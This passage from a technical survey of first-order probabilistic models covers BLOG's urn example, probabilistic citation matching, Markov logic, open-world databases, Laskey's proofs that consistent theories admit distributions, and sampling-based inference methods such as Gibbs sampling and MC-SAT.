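TrueColor(b) ~ Table(0.5, 0.5)
BallDrawn(d) ~ Uniform({Ball b})
ObsColor(d) = TrueColor(BallDrawn(d))
```

Suppose both draws are blue. If there is one ball, the probability of this result is 1/2, the chance that the ball is blue. If there are two, both are blue with probability 1/4, which makes two blue draws certain. They have different colours with probability 1/2, and then two blue draws have probability 1/4. The total for two balls is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. By Bayes' rule,

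P(one ball | two blue draws) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 3/8) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

We can also calculate the probability that both draws produced the same ball. If there is only one ball, they must have. With two balls, the probability of drawing the same ball twice and finding it blue is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability that both draws produced the same ball is therefore (1/2 + 1/4) / (1/2 + 3/8) = 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with 0.75 before the draws.

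More blue draws help surprisingly little:

| Blue draws in a row | P(one ball) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 0.615 |
| 5 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0.666 |
| without limit | 0.667 |

Repeated blue draws are evidence against an urn with one ball of each colour, and ten of them nearly rule it out. But an urn with two blue balls gives the same result as an urn with one, however many times we draw. Before any draws, one blue ball was twice as probable as two (1/2 × 1/2 against 1/2 × 1/4), and the blue draws cannot change that ratio. A green draw after a blue one would prove that there are two balls.

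More distinctive balls would help much more than extra draws. If there were 100 equally likely colours, two draws of the same colour would be the same ball with probability 0.997. After ten such draws, the probability of a single ball would be about 0.99. A paper's title is far more distinctive than a colour, so a program can often tell that two citations refer to the same paper.

In Milch's original version, the number of balls has a Poisson distribution with mean 6. The observer gets the colour wrong 20% of the time, so a green draw after a blue one is only weak evidence of a second ball.

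### Which citations refer to the same paper?

Citation matching is the task of grouping citations by the paper they refer to. Citations of the same paper can differ because authors abbreviate or reorder names, misspell titles and use different formats. In an example from Pasula and colleagues' paper, one citation gives the venue as the Twelfth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and another, probably of the same paper, gives it as the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

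Pasula and colleagues began with a probabilistic relational model and dropped the assumption that different names refer to different papers. A possible world in their model includes the number of papers, a grouping of the citations, and the true titles and authors. If every paper is equally likely to be cited, then

P(grouping | n papers) = n! / (n − m)! × 1 / nᵏ

where k is the number of citations and m is the number of different papers they refer to. For two citations and 1,000 papers, the probability that they refer to the same paper is 1/1000. The text has to overcome these long odds. If a shared source would make the two texts a million times more probable, the probability of a match rises to about 0.999.

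The rest of the model describes how a citation gets its text. True names come mostly from US census lists, and titles follow patterns learned from a large AI bibliography. A citation may then drop, change or add letters and words, or reduce a first name to an initial. The model also treats the division of each citation into authors, title and other parts as uncertain, but allows boundaries only at punctuation marks.

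In *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (first presented in 2006), Milch and Russell (2012) express a similar model in BLOG. The dependencies in the network vary between possible worlds. For example, a citation's text depends on the title of paper 7 only in worlds where the citation refers to paper 7. Possible worlds also contain papers that nobody has cited, but a program can leave their titles unassigned because those titles don't affect the citations.

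Ten citations can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so Pasula and colleagues estimated the probabilities by random sampling. They tested the method on four sets of several hundred citations of machine learning papers, grouped by hand. For comparison, they implemented CiteSeer's phrase-matching method, which merges citations with many words and phrases in common. A method failed on a paper if its group of citations for that paper had any missing or added. Phrase matching failed on 6% to 21% of the papers, depending on the set, and the probabilistic model on 3% to 7%.

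Pasula and colleagues also tried the model on a large collection of citations of Russell and Norvig's textbook. It grouped most of them correctly, but put citations with the same unlikely errors in a separate group. The model treated different people's errors as independent, but people often copy citations, including the errors, from other reference lists. They suggest adding a variable for the source of a copied citation.

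### Citation matching in Markov logic

*Entity Resolution with Markov Logic* (Singla and Domingos) gives each record its own constant and treats the equality of any two constants as an uncertain variable. The hard constraints on equality described earlier keep these decisions consistent. One weighted rule makes two fields more likely to be the same if they share a word. Another makes any two records different by default, and its weight sets how much evidence a match requires. The older Fellegi-Sunter method assesses each pair of records separately and resolves any inconsistencies afterwards.

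*Joint Inference in Information Extraction* (Poon and Domingos, 2007) uses Markov logic to divide citations into fields and, at the same time, match those that refer to the same paper. In one citation of a paper by Minton, a date and a full stop separate the author from the title. Another has no punctuation between them. Once the program detects that the two citations have similar titles, it can use the first citation to locate the title in the second.

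Simply merging the rules for the two tasks gave poor results. Most pairs of citations don't match, so the model gave any match a very low prior probability. Influence in Markov logic runs in both directions, so the model could also satisfy the matching rules by changing the label of a correctly identified title. Poon and Domingos solved the problem by writing separate rules to pass information between the two tasks.

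Their paper compares the results with those of earlier systems, including one from 2004 by Wellner and colleagues that passes several possible divisions of each citation on to the matching stage. The figures are the percentages of papers whose citations each system grouped perfectly:

| Method | Constraint satisfaction | Face recognition | Reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
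| Fellegi-Sunter | 84.3 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 50.6 |
| Phrase matching | 89 | 94 | 86 | 79 |
| Pasula and colleagues | 93 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Wellner and colleagues | 95.1 | 96.9 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| Poon and Domingos | 96.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 96.7 |

Markov logic did best on three of the four sets, though by only 0.1 points on face recognition. The high scores are less impressive than they look, because more than two-thirds of the papers have only one citation, and a program that never merged citations would group all of those perfectly.

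The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the language. Poon and Domingos trained their weights on three of the sets and tested them on the fourth, so their system learned from citations that people had already matched. Pasula and colleagues relied more on outside data, such as the census lists and 500 citations they had divided into fields by hand. Poon and Domingos argue that their system needed much less engineering.

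On Cora, another collection of citations, Markov logic grouped the citations perfectly for 78.1% of papers, compared with 62.7% for Fellegi-Sunter. Cora averages nearly ten citations per paper, so each group has more chances for an error. Markov logic found 94.3% of the matching pairs of citations, and 97.0% of the pairs it proposed were correct.

Doing both tasks together mainly helped with citations that had no clear boundary between author and title. It cut errors in dividing these citations into fields by 31% on the CiteSeer data and 50% on Cora. Only 9% of the CiteSeer citations were of this kind, so the overall reduction there was 2%.

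### The same urn in three languages

BLOG, multi-entity Bayesian networks and Markov logic can all represent the urn, but they treat the possible second ball differently.

In BLOG, a number statement creates the balls without naming them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012), which extends the language, treats unknown objects as interchangeable, and a label for one of them need not refer to the same object in different worlds. One therefore can't ask about a particular unknown ball, but one can ask whether some ball is green, or whether the first and second draws produced the same ball.

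In a multi-entity Bayesian network, the modeller would name both possible balls, say !B1 and !B2, and give Exists(!B2) a probability of 0.5. A query can then refer to !B2 directly. The modeller must also rule out drawing a ball that doesn't exist. If the number of balls has a Poisson distribution, it has no upper limit, so any finite list is an approximation. For a mean of 6, a list of 20 balls would be a very good approximation, since the probability of more than 20 is less than two in a million. Lists work less well for citations, where there may be thousands of unseen papers.

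In Markov logic, the modeller could use two constants, B1 and B2, and make B1 = B2 an uncertain statement. There is one ball if it is true and two if it is false. If the constants are equal, the colours must match, which leaves two possible worlds, while two separate balls have four colour combinations. With all weights at zero, the probability of one ball is therefore 2/6 rather than 1/2. Giving B1 = B2 a weight of ln 2, about 0.69, raises it to 1/2 before any draws, but adding the draws to the model requires further corrections.

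Equality between constants can reduce the number of objects but never raise it above the number of constants. In Singla and Domingos's approach, every object corresponds to at least one record, so a paper that nobody has cited doesn't appear. Some queries are about such papers, as in Milch's example of asking how likely it is that Leslie Kaelbling wrote a paper that none of the collected citations refer to. A modeller using Markov logic would have to add constants for the missing papers.

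Number statements are not unique to BLOG. De Raedt and Kimmig show that a probabilistic logic program can draw a number from a Poisson distribution and then create that many balls, numbered from 1. BLOG's contribution was to make this kind of step a basic part of the language.

### Facts missing from a database

A database may lack facts even about objects it already names. Programs that extract facts from the web find an enormous number and, as Friedman and Van den Broeck point out, keep only the most probable. Under the closed-world assumption, every discarded fact has probability zero. In *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2016), Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck proposed instead that each missing fact have an unknown probability between zero and some limit λ.

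The result is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the missing probabilities. The answer to a query is the interval from its lowest to its highest probability across these distributions.

Suppose a database gives a probability of 0.8 that Ben has written a paper with Ann. It has no entry for Ben with Carla, Dev or Eva, who are the only other possible co-authors. If λ is 0.1 and the facts are independent, the answers are:

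| Query | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has written with both Ann and Carla | 0 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Ben has written with both Carla and Dev | 0 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Ben has written with at least one of the four | 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Ben has written with none of them | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.20 |

Under the closed-world assumption, the first two statements are equally impossible, although the database contains evidence for half of the first. The upper limits reflect this difference.

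For the first three queries, setting every missing probability to zero gives the lower limit, and setting them all to λ gives the upper limit. For the last query it is the other way round. Friedman and Van den Broeck note that computing the interval is intractable for some first-order queries.

The intervals can also become too wide to be useful. If there were 100 possible co-authors without an entry instead of three, the interval for "at least one" would run from 0.80 to more than 0.99999. The upper limit assumes all 100 missing facts have probability 0.1, so Ben would have about ten unrecorded co-authors on average. Friedman and Van den Broeck therefore add constraints on the missing facts.

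The problem is worse if there are infinitely many possible facts. *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (2020) describes Ceylan and colleagues' method as a finite completion of a finite database. A fixed λ can't extend to infinitely many independent facts, because giving each a probability of 0.1 would make infinitely many of them true. The probabilities must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as in the earlier example with 2⁻ⁱ.

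An open-world database also has no built-in way to recognize when two names refer to the same object. If CiteSeer had stored its 100 textbooks in such a database, each would still have counted as a separate book, and the database would have assigned some probability to facts that nobody had recorded.

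## Can every first-order theory be given a probability distribution?

Every consistent first-order theory has at least one possible world where its axioms are true. Giving one such world probability 1 would satisfy the axioms, but it would also settle every question they leave open, such as whether there was a burglary in House 1. A useful distribution gives the axioms probability 1 and gives every sentence they leave open a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Laskey proved that multi-entity Bayesian networks can express such a distribution for any consistent theory with finitely many axioms. However, her construction includes a test that no algorithm can always complete, and no language of this kind covers every infinite set of axioms.

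### Probabilities for sentences

An older approach attaches probabilities directly to sentences and asks what they imply about other sentences. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson studied this question in 1986. Suppose A has probability 0.7 and the rule A ⇒ B has probability 0.8. The rule is false only if A is true and B is false, so that combination has probability 0.2. This leaves 0.5 for worlds where both are true. A is false in the remaining 0.3, and nothing determines how often B is true there:

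| A | B | Lowest P(B) | Even split | Highest P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| true | false | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| false | true | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| false | false | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Total for B** | | **0.5** | **0.65** | **0.8** |

The two numbers therefore only limit P(B) to between 0.5 and 0.8. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gets a single answer by choosing the distribution closest to a starting distribution among those that satisfy the constraints. If the four combinations start out equally probable, this gives the even split, so P(B) is 0.65.

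Probabilities assigned to sentences can also contradict each other. If A has probability 0.7, the rule cannot have probability 0.2, because the rule is true whenever A is false, which has probability 0.3. A Bayesian network with an arrow from A to B avoids both problems by requiring P(A), P(B | A) and P(B | not A). In the example, P(B | A) is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the missing number is P(B | not A).

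General statements need a further rule. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed one in 1964:

P(∀x F(x)) = the limit of P(F(t₁) ∧ … ∧ F(tₙ)) as n grows

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are all the names in the language. If the probability that the first n ships are all cloaked falls towards 0.1 as n grows, then "every ship is cloaked" has probability 0.1.

Gaifman's condition assumes that a general statement never fails only because of an unnamed object. Hutter and colleagues describe a world that contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … and some extra numbers without names. In this world, a property holds for every number except one of the unnamed ones. If this world has probability 1, the property holds for each named number with probability 1, but the statement that it holds for all numbers has probability 0.

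### Proportions and degrees of belief

"Three in a thousand houses were burgled" states a proportion, which describes a single possible world, such as one with 1,000 houses and three burglaries. In that world, House 1 either was burgled or was not. "House 1 was burgled with probability 0.003" states a degree of belief, which needs a distribution over many worlds. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, developed a logic that can express both kinds of statement.

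One way to get from a proportion to a degree of belief is to treat all the worlds that fit the proportion as equally probable. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three burgled houses out of 1,000, and 498,501 of them include House 1, so the probability that House 1 was burgled is 0.003. Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for the step from a proportion to a belief about an individual. Bacchus's procedure for building Bayesian networks relies on direct inference and uses a logic that can represent any Bayesian network.

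Laskey objects that in the logics of Halpern and Bacchus it is generally difficult to write a complete and consistent probabilistic theory, or to check that a theory is consistent. Bayesian networks have simple conditions that guarantee a consistent distribution, and she wanted such conditions for a first-order language.

### Why every MTheory has a distribution

Laskey proved that every MTheory has a joint distribution, even if it has infinitely many variables. The proof relies on Andrey Kolmogorov's theorem that if every finite group of variables has a joint distribution, and these distributions give the same probabilities for the variables they share, then one joint distribution covers all the variables.

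The proof is by induction on depth. The depth of a variable is the length of the longest chain of ancestors leading to it.

1. Variables of depth 0 have no ancestors. Treat them as independent and give each its default distribution. Kolmogorov's theorem then supplies a joint distribution for all of them.
2. Suppose that all variables of depth less than D already have a joint distribution. Take any finite group of variables with depth D or less. The ancestors of its depth-D variables all have lower depth, so they already have a joint distribution.
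3. Once the ancestors have values, each variable of depth D has a definite local distribution. Multiply these local distributions together, then average over the possible values of the ancestors.
4. The resulting distributions for finite groups agree with each other, so Kolmogorov's theorem joins them into one. Repeat from step 2 for the next depth.

Every variable in an MTheory has a finite depth, so the induction reaches all of them. Step 3 also relies on the rule that a local distribution must eventually stop changing as parents are added. Without that rule, a variable with infinitely many parents might have no definite distribution.

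### Axioms with probability zero

The existence theorem starts from MFrags, but a logical theory consists of axioms. To include an axiom, the modeller enters it as a finding, which means dividing by the axiom's probability. This is impossible if the axiom has probability zero, as general statements about infinitely many objects often do. Suppose there are infinitely many ships and each is cloaked with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the first 1,000 are all cloaked is about 0.00004, and the probability that every ship is cloaked is zero, even though "every ship is cloaked" is logically consistent.

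An event of probability zero can still happen. In Laskey's example, someone rolls a fair die forever. Each sequence of rolls has probability zero, although one of them must occur. The model still predicts that the share of fours will approach one in six. But if the modeller adds an axiom that has probability zero, the definition of conditional probability doesn't determine the new probabilities.

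### A distribution that rules nothing out

A sentence is satisfiable if it is true in at least one possible world. Laskey gets around the problem of zero probabilities by constructing a special MTheory in which every satisfiable sentence has a positive probability. It puts all the sentences with quantifiers in a list and settles them one by one:

- If a sentence contradicts the earlier choices, it becomes false.
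- If its negation contradicts the earlier choices, it becomes true.
- Otherwise, it becomes false with probability θ and true with probability 1 − θ, where θ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If "something is cloaked" becomes true, the process also picks an object as the example. The remaining facts, such as whether each of the other objects is cloaked, are random within the limits these choices set.

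Suppose θ is 0.5 and the list begins with "something is cloaked", followed by "everything is cloaked". The first sentence becomes true with probability 0.5. If it does, the second becomes true with probability 0.5. If nothing is cloaked, the second must be false, because first-order logic assumes that at least one object exists. Reversing the order changes the probabilities:

| Sentence | "Something" listed first | "Everything" listed first |
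|---|---|---|
| Something is cloaked | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Everything is cloaked | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Nothing is cloaked | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With θ at 0.5, a satisfiable sentence in position k has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. This is because the sentence is true in at least one world, and at each position up to k, the choice either must match that world or matches it with probability 0.5. For example, the tenth sentence, if satisfiable, has a probability of at least 1/1,024.

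This leads to a stronger result, also stated by Laskey and da Costa in the starship paper, that every consistent, finitely axiomatizable first-order theory can be given a probability distribution. A theory is finitely axiomatizable if everything in it follows from a finite list of axioms. Joining the axioms with "and" turns them into one sentence. If the theory is consistent, that sentence is satisfiable and has a positive probability, so the modeller can enter it as a finding and get a distribution over the theory's possible worlds.

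The result guarantees that a distribution exists, but not that it is sensible. The probabilities depend on θ and on the order of the list, neither of which is related to ships. A modeller still needs MFrags based on knowledge of the subject.

### Answers that settle without warning

The construction requires repeatedly checking whether a sentence is satisfiable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every first-order sentence. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of the contradiction if the sentence is contradictory, but it may go on forever if the sentence is satisfiable.

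Laskey's solution is to start with the probabilities for an undecided sentence and correct them if the search finds a contradiction. With θ at 0.5, there are three cases:

| Given the earlier choices | P(true) at first | P(true) in the end | Does the search end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence is contradictory | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Its negation is contradictory | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| Neither is contradictory | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

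The output is eventually correct in every case. If neither is contradictory, it is correct from the start, but nothing ever confirms this.

The definition of a local distribution in an MTheory allows such a procedure. It requires an algorithm whose output is correct from some step N onward. N must exist, but it need not be computable.

Two versions from February 2006 treat the problem differently. Laskey's technical report, dated 3 February, presents the construction without mentioning that the satisfiability checks are undecidable. The draft of 27 February adds the search procedure and changes how a function such as MachineLocation(m) gets its value. In the technical report, ruling out one identifier raises the probabilities of all the others, so they might never settle. In the draft, each identifier keeps its original probability unless the search rules it out. Only the probability of the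 value Absurd may keep changing forever, and the definition makes an exception for it. Laskey's journal article on the language followed in 2008.

The main consequence for users is that they may not know when to stop the program. If the shortest proof of a contradiction takes a million steps to find, the program will give a probability of 0.5 until then and 0 afterwards. Laskey proved that the successive situation-specific Bayesian networks converge on the right answer if the findings are consistent, but the proof gives no general way to calculate how far off the current answer is.

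Contradictory findings are easier to deal with. If the query consists only of the findings, the algorithm detects any contradiction after finitely many rounds. For other queries, it leaves out variables that cannot affect the answer, so it may miss a contradiction among them. Laskey sees a possible advantage in this, because a theory with a contradiction in one part can still give accurate answers about another.

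These difficulties don't arise in most models. The starship MTheory, for example, uses simple formulas for its local distributions, which don't require testing whether sentences are satisfiable.

### Infinitely many axioms

Some theories, such as the standard set theory ZFC, have infinitely many axioms. Another system, NBG, has essentially the same strength but only finitely many axioms, so Laskey's result applies to it if it is consistent. If NBG is inconsistent, her algorithm would in principle find the contradiction.

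Laskey suggests that this explains what it means to call an unproved mathematical statement "probably true". In the full distribution, every theorem has probability 1, even if nobody has proved it. A mathematician who considers a statement probable may therefore be relying on an approximation that further work could improve.

If a theory has infinitely many axioms, the modeller can add them one at a time. Each step may be well defined, but the resulting distributions don't always approach a limit, and the complete set of axioms may have probability zero.

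No single distribution can give every consistent set of axioms a probability above zero. For any model of an endless series of coin tosses, we can write one axiom per toss. Each axiom states the outcome that is less probable under the model given the earlier axioms, or tails if the two are equally probable. The axioms are consistent because each is about a different toss. But each outcome has a probability of at most 0.5 given the earlier ones, so the first ten axioms together have a probability below 0.001, and the whole set has probability zero.

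Laskey cites a related construction by Oakes from 1986, which takes any given probabilistic theory and produces an endless series of observations that falsifies its predictions. A new model could predict that series perfectly, but the same construction would then produce another series that falsifies the new model's predictions.

A language also cannot solve the problem by offering a different model for each set of axioms. An algorithm must be able to produce the description of an MTheory, and there are only countably many algorithms, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of tosses, so most of them have no MTheory of their own.

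### Markov logic in infinite domains

Markov logic has a different problem in infinite domains, where Z, the sum over all possible worlds, may be infinite. *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains* (Singla and Domingos, 2012; first presented in 2007) borrows a solution from statistical physics. The weights still determine the probabilities of any finite group of variables given values for all the others. A distribution over complete worlds is acceptable if it agrees with all these conditional probabilities. There may be one such distribution, several or none.

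At least one probability distribution exists if every variable in the ground network has finitely many neighbours. A variable's neighbours are the other variables that appear with it in some ground formula. The rule that friends have similar smoking habits doesn't meet this condition in an infinite population, because it connects Smokes(Anna) with Smokes(y) for every person y. A rule that connects each house only with the next one on the street meets it.

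The rule that everyone is loved by exactly one person has no acceptable distribution if its weight is infinite and there are infinitely many people. The rule doesn't distinguish between the people who might love Anna, so each must have the same probability of being the one who does. These probabilities must add up to 1, but their sum is zero if each is zero and infinite if each is positive.

Singla and Domingos point out that multi-entity Bayesian networks also exclude this dependency, because a local distribution must stop changing as parents are added. This restricts local distributions, not axioms. The rule is satisfiable, so it has positive probability in Laskey's special MTheory, and the modeller can enter it as a finding. That MTheory doesn't treat all identifiers alike. For example, the possible people could have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

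Other models have several acceptable distributions. One example is an endless square grid of cells that are each on or off, with a rule of weight 3 that neighbouring cells match. If all the cells are on, switching one off breaks four matches and multiplies the probability by e^−12, or about six in a million. Switching off a larger patch breaks every match along its boundary. One acceptable distribution therefore has nearly all cells on, and another has nearly all of them off. Any weighted mixture of the two is also acceptable, so the model doesn't determine the probability that a particular cell is on.

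Small enough weights guarantee a single distribution. For the grid, a weight below 0.5 satisfies Singla and Domingos's condition for this. A row of cells has only one distribution at any finite weight, because switching off a stretch of cells breaks at most two matches, however long the stretch is.

Singla and Domingos don't regard multiple distributions as a defect. In physics, these correspond to different states of the same material, such as liquid and gas. They expect something similar in very large social networks with strong word-of-mouth effects. But a user who wants one answer must add information about which state the system is in.

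Singla and Domingos also extend the earlier result about very large weights to some infinite domains. If every variable has finitely many neighbours and every object has exactly one name, a distribution that never violates the formulas exists exactly when the formulas are consistent.

No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary BLOG model defines a distribution. One reason is that a variable might depend on itself only in worlds where some complicated sentence is true, so checking for cycles requires finding out whether that sentence can be true. BLOG's conditions also exclude some simple models, such as Singla and Domingos's example of a chain of states that extends infinitely far back, with each state depending on the one before it. Markov logic can represent this chain because each state has only two neighbours.

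### Learning general rules

Hutter and colleagues construct a distribution over sentences more directly than Laskey does, and in a logic more expressive than first-order logic. They list all the sentences that are true in some world where, roughly, the names in the language are enough to reveal every exception to a general statement. For each sentence, they choose one such world in which it is true, and they give the world chosen for the i-th sentence a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total for the chosen worlds where it is true, so every sentence on the list has a positive probability.

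A similar method works for any consistent first-order theory with a countable vocabulary, even one with infinitely many axioms. The list contains only sentences consistent with the axioms, and the chosen worlds must also satisfy the axioms. This proves that a distribution exists for each such theory, but it doesn't provide a program for computing it, because making the list still requires knowing which sentences are satisfiable.

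Positive probabilities matter for learning because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose "every ship is cloaked" starts with probability 0.1, and each ship is cloaked with probability 0.5 if the statement is false. After five cloaked ships in a row, the statement's probability is 0.78, and after ten it is 0.99.

Hutter and colleagues prove that two properties are necessary and sufficient for the probability of every general statement on their list to approach 1 as confirmed instances accumulate. The distribution must satisfy Gaifman's condition and give every sentence on the list a positive probability.

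A stricter requirement, that every satisfiable sentence have a positive probability, can conflict with Gaifman's condition. Suppose the only name in the language is A. The sentence "A is cloaked but something else is not" is satisfiable because an unnamed object could be uncloaked. But under Gaifman's condition, "everything is cloaked" has the same probability as "A is cloaked", so the first sentence has probability zero. Adding names to the language resolves the conflict, and a multi-entity Bayesian network provides them through its unlimited supply of identifiers.

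## How are queries answered, and what does it cost?

The most direct way to answer a query is to ground all the templates and run a standard algorithm on the ground network. This works for small domains, but the network grows quickly with the number of objects. For 1,000 people, a rule about one person has 1,000 groundings, a rule about two people has a million, and a rule about three people, such as the rule that friends of friends are friends, has a billion.

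Types reduce these numbers because a program then substitutes only objects of the right kind. Richardson and Domingos's database about a computer science department has 2,707 constants, of which 442 are people. Types cut the groundings of the predicate AdvisedBy from more than 7.3 million to 195,364. The whole model still has 4,106,841 true-or-false variables, and only 3,380 of them are true.

### Exact answers and relevant variables

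Answering a query exactly requires adding up the probabilities of possible worlds, as in the alarm table, and n true-or-false variables can have 2ⁿ worlds. Standard algorithms avoid listing them all if the graph has few connections. But exact inference in Markov networks is #P-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as counting the assignments that make an arbitrary propositional formula true, and every known method for that takes exponential time in the worst case.

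A program can often save work by grounding only the part of the network that affects the query, as in a situation-specific Bayesian network. Richardson and Domingos's version for Markov logic starts from the query variables and adds their neighbours, then those variables' neighbours, and so on. It stops at any variable whose value is known, because nothing beyond that variable can affect the query through it.

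Evidence can also make ground formulas irrelevant. Suppose we know who is friends with whom, and each of the 1,000 people has ten friends. The rule that friends have similar smoking habits is then automatically true for 990,000 of its million groundings, so the program can ignore them. In the worst case, though, answering the query still requires the whole network.

### Gibbs sampling

If the relevant network is still too large for an exact answer, a program can estimate the answer from a sample of possible worlds. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods take a random walk from world to world, designed so that in the long run they visit each world in proportion to its probability. Richardson and Domingos use Gibbs sampling, which changes one variable at a time:

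1. Fix the observed variables at their known values and give the others arbitrary values.
2. Choose an unobserved variable and calculate the probability that it is true, given the current values of its neighbours.
3. Set it to true with that probability, and otherwise to false.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. After an initial period, record how often the query is true.

Step 2 is cheap because it involves only the ground formulas that contain the chosen variable. Let S₁ be the total weight of those that are true if the variable is true, and S₀ the total weight of those that are true if it is false. Then

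P(variable is true | neighbours) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁))

In the earlier example, Anna and Bob count each other as friends and Anna smokes. The cancer rule has weight 1.5, and the friendship rule has weight 1.1 in each direction. If Bob has no cancer in the current world, making him a smoker satisfies both friendship formulas, for a total weight of 2.2, while making him a non-smoker satisfies the cancer rule, for 1.5. The sampler therefore makes him a smoker with probability 0.67. If he does have cancer, the probability is 0.90. As the sampler alternately resamples Bob's smoking and his cancer, the share of sampled worlds in which he smokes approaches the exact answer, 0.85.

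Near-certain rules can trap the sampler. Suppose the only rule is that Anna and Bob have the same smoking habits, with weight 10, and we have no evidence. By symmetry, Anna smokes with probability 0.5. If the sampler starts in a world where neither smokes, it must change one of them first to reach a world where both smoke. At each step, it makes that first change with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about one in 22,000, and half the time it reverses the change on the next step. A switch takes about 44,000 steps on average, so a run of 10,000 steps would usually give an estimate of 0 or 1. With a hard constraint, the sampler would never switch.

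Richardson and Domingos reduce the problem by running the sampler several times, each from a highly probable world found by local search. They also jointly update mutually exclusive variables, such as those for the possible values of one attribute. Neither step lets a single run cross between distant groups of probable worlds.

### MC-SAT

In 2006, Poon and Domingos, in *Sound and Efficient Inference with Probabilistic and Deterministic Dependencies*, introduced MC-SAT, which can change many variables in one step. Each step has two parts:

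1. Among the ground formulas that are true in the current world, select each one at random with probability 1 − e^−w, where w is its weight.
2. Choose the next world at random from all those where the selected formulas are true, giving each the same chance.

MC-SAT selects a rule with weight 10 more than 99.99% of the time. In the example, the next world is then equally likely to be the one where both people smoke or the one where neither does, so the sampler can switch between them in a single step. When it doesn't select the rule, it can also move to a world where only one of them smokes, which gives those worlds their small share of the probability. In tests on matching records and classifying linked objects, Poon and Domingos found that MC-SAT greatly outperformed Gibbs sampling across a wide range of problem sizes and proportions of near-certain rules.

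Part 2 is the difficult part because even finding one world that satisfies a set of formulas can be hard. *Tuffy* (2011), a paper on a database system for Markov logic, explains that MC-SAT uses the program SampleSAT, which combines two kinds of local search. One, WalkSAT, repeatedly picks a violated formula and changes one of its variables. Half the time it picks the variable at random, and otherwise it picks the one whose change reduces the violations most.

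MC-SAT's proof of correctness assumes that every satisfying world is equally likely to be sampled, but SampleSAT doesn't guarantee this. *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) cites complex examples in which estimates based on SampleSAT were highly inaccurate.

MC-SAT also needs explicit logical formulas to select from, and neural Markov logic networks have none because they replace the weighted formulas with neural networks. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) reports that existing implementations use variants of Gibbs sampling, which still work poorly when the model has learned near-certain constraints. Adding noise to the training data makes sampling easier, but the model then learns the distribution of the noisy data and can only approximate a hard constraint.

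### Sampling when objects come and go

In an open-universe model, a step of the random walk may also have to create, merge or delete objects. Milch and Russell use the Metropolis-Hastings method, which proposes a change and then decides whether to accept it. If the current world is s and the proposed one is s′, the probability of accepting the change is

min(1, [p(s′) × q(s | s′)] / [p(s) × q(s′ | s)])

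where p is the probability of a world and q(s′ | s) is the probability of proposing s′ from s. Suppose that merging two papers into one would make the world four times as probable, and the program is as likely to propose the merger as to propose undoing it. It then always accepts the merger and accepts the reverse change a quarter of the time, so it spends four times as long in the merged world.

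For citation matching, the program picks two citations with similar text. If they currently refer to the same paper, it proposes a new paper and divides the citations at random between the old paper and the new one. If they refer to different papers, it may propose merging them. It also proposes new titles and authors for the papers involved, and drops any papers and researchers that no longer have a citation.

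A complete world may have infinitely many variables, so Milch and Russell's sampler visits partial worlds instead. Each partial world represents all the complete worlds that agree with it. Milch and Russell prove that the sampler converges to the right answer if the partial worlds don't overlap, cover every world that fits the evidence, and each determine the answer to the query. A partial world must also include the parents of every variable in it, so that its probability is a product of local probabilities.

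Unseen objects are interchangeable, so the program multiplies the probability of one numbering of the papers by the number of possible numberings, instead of recording which numbered paper a citation refers to. The number of possible numberings is the n! / (n − m)! in Pasula and colleagues' formula. Most of the factors cancel when the program compares two neighbouring worlds.

Most of the other probabilities cancel too, because a change affects only the variables involved and their children. The main exception in this model is the total number of papers. Each paper's chance of being cited depends on that total, so changing it takes longer when there are more citations.

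This general program was about five times slower than one written specifically for citations. On four sets of roughly 300 to 500 citations, it took between 60 and 99 seconds to draw 10,000 samples, compared with 12 to 19 seconds for the specialized program. The two programs were similarly accurate. The modeller still had to write the rules for proposing splits and mergers.

Without such rules, the BLOG software draws a new value for a variable from its local distribution and ignores the variable's children until it decides whether to accept the change. If the children are strong evidence, it rejects nearly every proposal. Gibbs sampling takes the children into account, but in an open-universe model a new value can change which other variables exist. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, solve this problem in three steps:

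1. Keep only the variables that the world needs whatever value the chosen variable has.
2. Build one partial world for each possible value, drawing any additional variables from their local distributions.
3. Choose one of these worlds at random, in proportion to their weights.

Each world's weight is the probability of the chosen variable's value, times the probabilities of any of its children kept in step 1, divided by the number of unobserved variables in that world. The division compensates for how often the sampler will pick the same variable again.

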